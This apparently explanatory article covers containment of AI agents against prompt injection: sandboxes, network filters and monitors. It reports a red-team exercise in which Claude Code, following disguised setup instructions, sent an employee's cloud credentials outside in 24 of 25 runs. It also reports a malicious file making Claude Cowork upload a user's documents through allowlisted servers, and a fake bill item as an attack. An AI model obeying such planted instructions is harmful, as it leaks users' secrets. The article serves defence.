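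Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that blocks network access by default. The sandbox reduced requests for the user's permission by 84%.

An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why Anthropic puts these limits first. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a monitor that scans tool outputs would not have scanned them. Blocking either the outgoing connection or access to the credentials would have stopped the theft.

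Limiting what an agent can access also makes an alarm less useful, because stopping an attack then prevents less harm. If many alarms are false, an alarm that would justify interrupting an agent with access to every contract may not justify interrupting one that can read only public web pages.

The main objection to relying on containment is that an attacker can misuse the access an agent needs to do its job. An email assistant has to read contracts and send messages, and those two abilities are enough for an injection to leak a contract. A company could restrict the assistant to emailing known recipients, but then the assistant couldn't answer a new customer.

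Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Cowork. The virtual machine allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needed to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers, using the attacker's key. The network filter approved the connection because the address was on its list. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only the key issued for the user's session. It also recommends scanning tool outputs before the agent reads them, because after a successful attack the log may show only an authorised action.

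This objection supports checking what the agent reads and does, but the check doesn't have to use activations. A monitor could help most when a planted instruction asks for something the agent has permission to do, such as forwarding a contract. It has less to detect when the attacker supplies false information instead of an instruction. In Russinovich's adaptive tests on banking tasks, the most effective attack was a fake item on a bill the user had asked the agent to pay. Software can require that an account number come from the user or a source the user named, but the fake item would pass that check too, because the user named the bill.
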